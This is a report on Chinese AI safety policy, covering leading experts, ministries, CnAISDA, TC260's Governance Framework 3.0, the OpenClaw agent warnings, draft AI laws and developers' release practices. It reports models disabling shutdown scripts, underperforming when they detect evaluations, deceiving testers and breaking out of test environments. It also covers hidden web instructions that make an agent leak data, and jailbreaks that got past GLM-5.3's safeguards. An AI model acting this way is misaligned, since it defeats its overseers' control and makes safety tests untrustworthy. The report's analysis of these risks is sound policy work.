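Official journals mostly publish essays by people who already hold power. Yin Hejun, the science minister, warned against suppressing innovation through poor governance in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote for the same magazine in September 2026. His essay that April in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, listed the technology contest between great powers as a threat alongside espionage, terrorism and separatism, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

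### What the leading experts believe

Eight experts come up repeatedly in accounts of Chinese AI safety policy.

| Expert | Main post | Channel of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI | China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; received a public letter of praise from Xi |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of the national committee on AI governance; directs Beijing's city-level AI safety institute |
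| Zheng Nanning | Former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University | Briefed the Politburo in April 2025 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Chair professor at Tsinghua | Member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering; public lectures |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |
| Yu Xiaohui | Head of CAICT | Leads a think tank that advises the industry ministry and tests models |
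| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice foreign minister with contacts in both governments |

Yao and Zeng are the most alarmed. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 Yao predicted that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. Zeng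 also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

Several of these quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compiled to show that China is willing to coordinate. The selection therefore leaves out people who disagree.

Zhang expects a longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In a lecture in December 2025, Zhang said it was 15 to 20 years away. But Zhang warned that the threat of people using AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. Interacting agents could also set off unpredictable chains of failures. Yu Xiaohui gave a similar warning about weapons in July 2025. It carried weight because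 Yu's think tank helps to write standards and evaluate models.

Xue and Fu treat AI risk more as a problem of international relations. Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper in which several Chinese institutions called AI safety a global public good. In April 2026, Xue described existing agreements on AI as "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". In an article for the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025, Fu admitted that geopolitical tension left little hope for scientific collaboration, but urged the leading AI powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks.

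Fu also defended open models, writing that although they may be easier to misuse, their faults are easier to find. The argument suits the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, though that doesn't make it wrong. But finding a dangerous fault in a released model does not help much if nobody can recall the copies.

Some of the prominent scientists hold positions that are not fully worked out. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews years of comments by Huang Tiejun of Peking University and two other leading figures. It finds their concerns broadly reasonable but "somewhat fuzzy" in the details, as if they had never had to defend them against determined critics.

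### Sceptics and wider opinion

Other influential Chinese institutions do not share the alarm. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank gives loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. This argument is about timing, so it becomes weaker as models improve. The foreign ministry was blunter in September 2026, when it dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", although it objected to the proposal and the motives behind it as much as to the claims of risk.

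Another kind of scepticism rests on confidence in the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of an AI apocalypse feel remote and Western to many people in China. On this view, if an AI system went rogue, the authorities could cut its power, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. The Chinese state could probably do this faster than most. But officials would first have to notice that something was wrong, and Yao fears that a sufficiently intelligent model would hide it. They also couldn't switch off copies running in other countries.

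Company leaders seem to have moved closer to the scientists' view of how powerful AI will become, but not of how dangerous it will be. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming). By November 2026, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that Chinese AI companies now believed in AGI but not in superintelligence far beyond it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Zheng had warned a year earlier that this process could take AI beyond human control.

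It is hard to say which of these views is typical, because surveys of Chinese AI researchers are scarce. The closest substitute is a 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. About 43% of respondents opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, 35% supported one and 21% were neutral or unsure. That level of support matters because these universities train many of China's future AI researchers. But students' views may differ from those of working researchers, and the survey predates the current generation of models.

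### The security and industrial ministries

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026 is the fullest recent account of what China's security establishment fears from AI. Chen runs the Ministry of State Security, which handles both espionage and counter-espionage. The Chinese text carried by the financial news site JRJ (2026) lists six risks:

- **Political security:** hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
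- **Cyberattacks:** models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find software flaws and build attacks on Chinese infrastructure.
- **Espionage and leaks:** foreign agencies gather data with AI, while Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- **Technological monopoly:** some countries use trade blacklists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
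- **Social governance:** opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions can amplify bias and blur responsibility, while the law falls behind.
- **Warfare:** AI has gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

The list does not include loss of control. The nearest item, on social governance, is about who answers for an automated decision, not whether people can stop the system. Chen almost certainly knew about the issue, since Xi had called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control", and three days before the essay appeared, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk.

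Five of the six risks involve foreign rivals or hostile forces, and much of this selection is probably explained by the work of Chen's ministry, which deals with spies and subversion. Chen thinks the United States is largely responsible for these dangers, which makes it difficult for the two countries to cooperate against them. Cooperation on loss of control would be easier, since a system that escaped its developers would threaten both countries. A scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai has argued for treating existential risk from AI as a national security issue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. If that view prevailed, existential risk from AI could become part of the security agencies' work.

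Chen's proposals include stronger security reviews, dedicated laws, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The platform could also detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems, but only if officials told its operators to look for it. None of these proposals implies slower development. In Cowhig's translation (2026) of the essay's opening, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, discusses the essay alongside Beijing's refusal to slow down.

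Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the main tension in China is between control and speed. The Party wants to spread AI through the economy quickly, but it also wants to keep control of any technology that could weaken its authority. Americans who expect China to share their debate over whether to slow down may therefore miss the debate it is having.

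Chinese policy fits Lee's description well. The first draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI was restrictive, but the final version gave equal emphasis to development and security, as the government tried to revive growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Zheng's speech concerned the same tension. Zheng warned that faster deployment can bring a company or country a temporary advantage but is likely to weaken human oversight.

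Still, the Party can control who may offer a chatbot and what it tells users even if no one can control the model itself. Lee's analysis explains why Chinese leaders find it easy to call for human control of AI, but it doesn't show whether they will fund the research that would make such control possible.

Ministries can act quickly when a risk is visible. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster", spread rapidly. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual", and posts about it on the social network Xiaohongshu received more than a million views. TC260 followed with a draft guide to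 installing, using and removing the software safely.

### CnAISDA and its authority

In February 2025, during the Paris summit, several of the leading experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Several Chinese panellists had publicly welcomed the idea of such a body at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and some set up websites on which they claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

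The government avoided choosing between them by backing a network, CnAISDA, which brings together Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and others. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou appear among its leaders, and Fu has been its main public spokesperson. Its founding document calls for warning thresholds for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". That goal is unusual among recent institutes. Neither France nor India mentioned the danger of losing control of advanced AI when announcing its own institute in January 2025.

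CnAISDA has had little means of pursuing that goal. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The three researchers conclude that it has taken "little substantive action" against risks that could affect the whole world.

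CnAISDA's place in the government is also unclear. Fu said at the launch that it had government support, and in July 2025 Huo of the NDRC became the first official to confirm this publicly. But neither explained which ministry it answers to or whether any ministry must take its advice. AI Frontiers describes it as more of a platform for talking to foreigners. After the Party leadership called for oversight in July 2024, many observers had expected an institute that would test frontier models.

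The name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. This may be a small matter of presentation, but it fits the view in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that China wanted to be included after initially being left out of the international network of safety institutes.

CnAISDA can still be useful to foreign governments as a single place to find people who understand frontier risks and can talk to Chinese officials. An institute could start there to compare testing methods, but a government would have to go to the ministries to get Chinese companies to accept a binding limit.

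### Do the scientists change policy?

The best evidence that these experts shape policy is that their language has spread. Xue's committee wrote human control into its norms in 2021. Premier Li Qiang argued in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, and in July 2026 Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the Carnegie analyst Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

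Diplomacy could explain part of this record. Li and Xi both spoke at the World AI Conference, which has a large foreign audience, and "human control" is too vague to commit anyone to anything. The *Qiushi* article is harder to explain this way, because Party officials are the journal's main readers. But it came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, some readers took it as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for slower development.

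Singer and colleagues think both explanations are partly right. They think the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions, while the experts behind it are genuinely worried. That seems right, because Yao and Zheng gave some of their starkest warnings in Shanghai, and Zeng supported a pause that the Chinese government has never endorsed. People who only wanted to help Chinese diplomacy would have had little reason to do either.

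These experts are sincere, but Colville of the China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the government standards of March 2025, so the same expert may discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners and help write political tests for chatbots at home.

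These ideas enter China through the media as well as through the scientists. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four recent Western essays on AI safety. The Chinese summaries were credible and conveyed the authors' urgency, though they often left out rivalry with the United States and the Party's control of society. Some of the change in official language might therefore have happened without Yao or Xue.

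Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, but the leadership took years to mention loss of control prominently. By contrast, several agencies responded to OpenClaw within about six weeks, because people were already installing software with known flaws. Chinese ministries evidently respond faster to incidents than to warnings. Still, earlier expert work affected the response to OpenClaw. An industry alliance linked to CAICT had already developed standards for agents, and 13 companies had signed commitments on agent safety by early February.

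So far, the concerned scientists have changed what Chinese leaders talk about more than what Chinese companies have to do. They would probably have much more influence after a serious incident, when officials would need technical proposals quickly. Zhou's working group would be well placed to supply them because it already includes the country's leading safety laboratory, the police ministry's researchers and the national cybersecurity emergency team.

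## China's AI safety rules and the 2026 Governance Framework

China has no general AI law. After a 3 November 2026 briefing by the NDRC, China's planning agency, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026) reported that the government would move faster towards one. For now, companies must follow separate regulations, most of them from the CAC, China's main regulator of online content and AI services. There is also a much larger body of standards and guidance. Most of what Chinese regulators have written about catastrophic risk is in the guidance, which companies have no legal duty to follow.

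### Binding rules

| Rule | Date | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | File details of algorithms that can shape public opinion |
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Assess and file a model before offering it to the public |
| Measures on labelling | In force September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Nothing new |
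| Measures on ethics review | Issued April 2026 | Have an ethics committee review AI projects before they go ahead |
| Rules on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Protect users of services that offer emotional company, especially minors |

The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these but requires the least. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, providing data and computing power, and strengthening ethics guidelines and oversight. As Concordia AI points out, the article is in a chapter about state support and places no new obligations on developers.

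The rules on AI companions are much more specific. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final text with the draft of December 2025. The CAC and four other agencies narrowed the rules to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", so tutoring bots and office assistants are exempt. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. Companies must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But the agencies tightened the protections for children. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

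Most of these duties begin when a company offers a service to the public. Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including some from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in *Science* in 2025 that the rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A company can therefore train a powerful model, use it internally and publish its weights without filing it with the CAC. The ethics measures are a partial exception. They cover research projects at universities and companies, and require an extra round of expert review for high-risk ones. How much they will restrain frontier developers depends on supporting standards that official institutes have yet to write.

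### What a chatbot developer must do before release

Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures requires a company offering an AI service to the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers general-purpose chatbots.

TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI, which were published in February 2024 and later became a national standard, set out the details of the assessment. The company's staff first inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also needs a list of forbidden keywords, normally with at least 10,000 entries.

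It then tests the model by writing at least 2,000 questions covering the standard's 31 risks, sampling at least 1,000 of them, and checking that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A model could pass that test by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so a third set contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

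The company sends its self-assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. Officials can test the model themselves before the application goes to the CAC in Beijing. Although the process is called "filing", the company cannot legally launch the service until the filing succeeds, and it must then display the model's name and filing number. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model can usually follow a simpler registration procedure.

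The company must also label its chatbot's output. AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry a label users can notice where the rules require one, and files must contain hidden data identifying the provider.

Besides political content, the standard covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of its risk categories covers a model resisting its operators or helping someone develop a pathogen. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* likewise found that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

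### How the Governance Framework has changed

TC260 covers those frontier risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It issued the first version in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped draft the document, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released", 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

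TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including the possibility that humans lose control of AI.

Version 1.0 mainly covered inherent and application risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covered derivative risks such as job losses in more detail and added principles for trustworthy AI. It also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered that acknowledgement significant but the remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from such models.

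The biggest change in version 3.0 is its attention to AI that acts. Agents, robots and AI-enabled cyberattacks each have their own heading, and a nine-page appendix covers managing the risks of agents, such as an agent having more permissions than it needs or an attacker planting false information in its memory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!", 2026). Wen said that since late 2025, models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and what they do online now affects the physical world.

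Some of the framework is also aimed at the United States. TC260 lists among the supply chain risks "certain countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips and software. American officials would probably refuse to discuss that item as a safety problem, so the framework's list of risks could not serve unchanged as the agenda for talks.

### Loss of control and biological misuse

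TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated loss of control as a problem for the future. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take power from humans.

Version 3.0 lists early forms of this behaviour among the flaws of current models. According to TC260, a model pursuing a goal may obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text describes industry reports of models disabling shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately doing worse on tests once they detected an evaluation, and breaking out of their test environments into real computer systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt models and to trust the results of safety tests.

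The preface goes further, stating that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through "recursive self-improvement". It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Zheng Nanning said something similar in Shanghai a year earlier.

The general principles are less concrete. They call for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. On catastrophic risks, TC260 wants to "actively study" guidelines that everyone could agree on, so it evidently doesn't think any exist yet. The principles also make promoting innovation the "first priority".

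The series has covered biological misuse since Version 1.0, which warned that AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of their training sets. Version 2.0 described the danger as losing control of knowledge about such weapons, which is also how the Tsinghua glossary uses the term. Version 2.0 also pointed out that a model can combine its training with material it retrieves, so filtering the training data is only a partial defence.

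Other official documents have been inconsistent in addressing AI's biological risks. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control warned about AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses), but Concordia AI notes that its section on biological weapons does not mention AI. Concordia AI also reports that the CAC had flagged risks from combining AI with biology by 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out.

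### What the framework asks of developers

Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for people who develop models and for those who build, operate or use applications. It recommends that companies include safety requirements at every stage from design to withdrawal and match their precautions to the risk. TC260 grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

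*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on", 2026), from the state radio broadcaster CNR, explains how the testing should work. A company evaluates its own system, an outside body checks the results, and regulators do further spot checks. Tests should change as the technology does. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails were still missing. Those tests would need to be in place before another country could accept Chinese test results.

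Wen said that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard for judging companies. That probably makes it stronger than ordinary voluntary guidance, because the CAC can refuse a company permission to launch. The effect will depend on which parts officials check. A company that faces a 2,000-question test on prohibited content and a general request to prevent deception will spend more effort on the test.

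### CAICT's case for giving loss of control a lower priority

A 58-page report from November 2025 by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked AI risks by how severe and likely the harm was and how mature the technology behind it was. Severe harms that are likely with today's systems ranked highest. Leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they were likely but less severe. Loss of control over AGI was a medium-to-low priority because CAICT rated the potential harm as very high but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. CAICT still recommended monitoring the risk and preparing technical defences.

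This is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should do this year. It works less well for irreversible harm, because the defences have to be ready before the first case and may take years to develop. The estimate of likelihood also looks weaker after the incidents in TC260's box. A model that disables a shutdown script has done something its operators were trying to prevent, even though that is far from taking over the world.

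Concordia AI reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark in February 2026, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that officials had not yet decided what they thought about it.

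### OpenClaw and emergency response

The official warnings about the OpenClaw agent show how the authorities act when they don't wait for a new law. They issued the warnings through different channels for different audiences.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Channel | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry | Vulnerability database | Security flaws in certain versions |
| Mid-March | National cybersecurity emergency team | Public warning | Hidden instructions, malicious plug-ins, misunderstood requests |
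| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Popular manual | Use of the agent to spread misinformation |
| By early April | TC260 | Draft practice guide | Safe installation, use and removal |

The vulnerability notice was mostly useful to specialists. The emergency team's warning reached a much wider public after *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, covered it and WeChat users forwarded the article more than 100,000 times. The team then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. An industry alliance tested the security of cloud providers' platforms and collected good practices. Focusing on cloud providers was practical because one provider can make the software safer for many customers at once.

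All of these measures were warnings, advice or voluntary tests. TC260 followed with a 90-page report that identified 11 threats to agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Lasting standards take longer to develop, and agents may be quite different by the time these are ready.

In September 2025, TC260 issued emergency-response guidelines for incidents at AI companies. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security would be at the top level. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams, hold drills, watch their systems for unusual activity, and suspend or retrain a model if necessary. They should also report significant incidents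 to regulators.

This would be a useful base for exchanging warnings with other countries, because a government can only pass on incidents it has heard about. But the guidelines do not mention loss of control. If a model escaped from a test environment and developers stopped it before it disrupted any service, the incident might receive a low grade or none, even though this is the kind of near miss foreign developers would most want to know about.

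### The draft AI laws

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Meanwhile, groups of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, and the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) have written their own drafts. In early 2026 both groups published proposals that discussed extreme risks. The CASS group wants developers of large general-purpose models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life, and to guard against catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures.

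Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group, has proposed the strongest power, a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The government could surely stop a domestic company without such a law, but with an explicit power, companies would know what to expect and Beijing would have a legal way to carry out an international agreement.

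A third group, at Nanjing University, published a draft in April 2026. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and leaves most details to later regulations. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk category includes AI in critical infrastructure, courts and healthcare, as well as systems that could create systemic risks because they can spread or make automated decisions on a large scale.

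In two state-media articles that month, opponents argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law because a detailed statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal experts have not reached a consensus. Local legislatures may settle some of the questions first. *AI立法地方探路* ("Local AI laws scout the way", 2026), in the state news magazine 瞭望, describes their AI laws as trial runs for national safety regulation. The NDRC's announcement in November makes a national law more likely but leaves open whether it will include Zhou's power to halt development.

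### Is China stricter than the United States?

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts believe China already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI rules, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why Americans should then lead the discussion of AI safety. China does have more national rules, but how the two countries compare differs across political content, consumer protection and catastrophic risk.

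China is far stricter than the United States on political content. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market because of its answers about politics, whereas the US Constitution's protection of free speech would make a similar American system almost impossible. Chinese developers spend time and money complying with these rules, but the rules do little for the kind of safety that matters for an international agreement.

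China's consumer protection rules for AI are more uniform than America's, with national rules on labelling and AI companions. Much of America's regulation in this area comes from the states. The *AI Governance Handbook* lists binding laws in Colorado, Texas and California, and California also has rules on AI-generated content and companion chatbots. Chinese rules are not always harsh on companies. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a user harmed by generative AI software must generally show that the provider was at fault, though greater autonomy raises the provider's duty of care. The court takes a stricter approach to robots.

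California has gone further than China in legislating on catastrophic risk. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law is still modest, because it does not require approval before release or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. China's closest equivalents, the framework and the emergency guidelines, are not binding.

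China does have an advantage if its leaders decide to act. Companies already need the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot, so officials could add questions about pathogens or tests for deception to that process without waiting for an AI law. That would help prevent misuse of public chatbots. It would not cover models that companies keep for internal use or publish only as weights, and a dangerous model could do serious harm in either form.

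## How Chinese developers test their models and release their weights

Chinese rules largely exempt the open release of models, so developers have mostly decided for themselves what to test before they publish weights. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says China does not require regular red teaming of frontier models. The system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese.

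### What the companies have promised

Zhipu made the most demanding promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined a group of mostly Western companies in promising to define the level of severe risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company was supposed to publish its framework for doing this by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

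The domestic pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024 required less of them. It came from the AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT on testing, and did not set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

At first, these promises produced little published evidence. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in July 2026 still generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that laboratories with too little computing power will test less thoroughly. Thorough tests of AI agents do use a lot of computing power, but a shortage of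 chips doesn't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests it has already run.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards first, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick. At first only trusted partners could use the model, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

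Zhipu had good reason to hesitate, because its own tests showed that GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at turning flaws into working attacks. The score on ExploitBench, which measures this skill, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. The score on CyberGym, which measures the ability to find flaws, rose more modestly, from 77.2 to 84.5. The larger gain was therefore in the skill that matters more to attackers than to defenders, who mainly need to find flaws.

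The model also helped defenders. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu worked with two universities and several Chinese security firms and used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 of the flaws were medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS.

Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, after what it called two additional weeks of safety assessment. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu opens GLM-5.3's weights, with a focus on agentic programming and cyber defence"). This condition affects large cloud companies but does not stop criminals, who would ignore a licence anyway.

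Zhipu described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. The first two depend on software around the model, so people who download the weights can run the model without them. The third is also weak, if Anthropic's tests are right. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the weights can check it.

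Zhipu's two-week delay left software makers very little time to fix flaws before attackers could get a new tool. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview months earlier and given access to selected defenders, who had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The delay would have been more dangerous if GLM-5.3 had been the first model of its kind.

Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence by its Kimi models and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Any limits Moonshot adds to its own service cannot affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. ByteDance's department will make little difference to releases unless it has the power to block them.

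### DeepSeek's conditions for open weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy treats offering a model online and publishing its weights as separate decisions, so DeepSeek can approve a model for online use but withhold its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first frontier risk policy designed for open weights.

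DeepSeek considers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns it to a tier.

| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
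| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so a model with mediocre average scores can still face the strictest conditions if it is unusually good at one area, such as chemistry. DeepSeek also says that a model's abilities are only part of the risk. It distinguishes between a model that could deceive people and one that tends to do so, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI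 risk policy, with stricter review before its strongest models become open") (2026).

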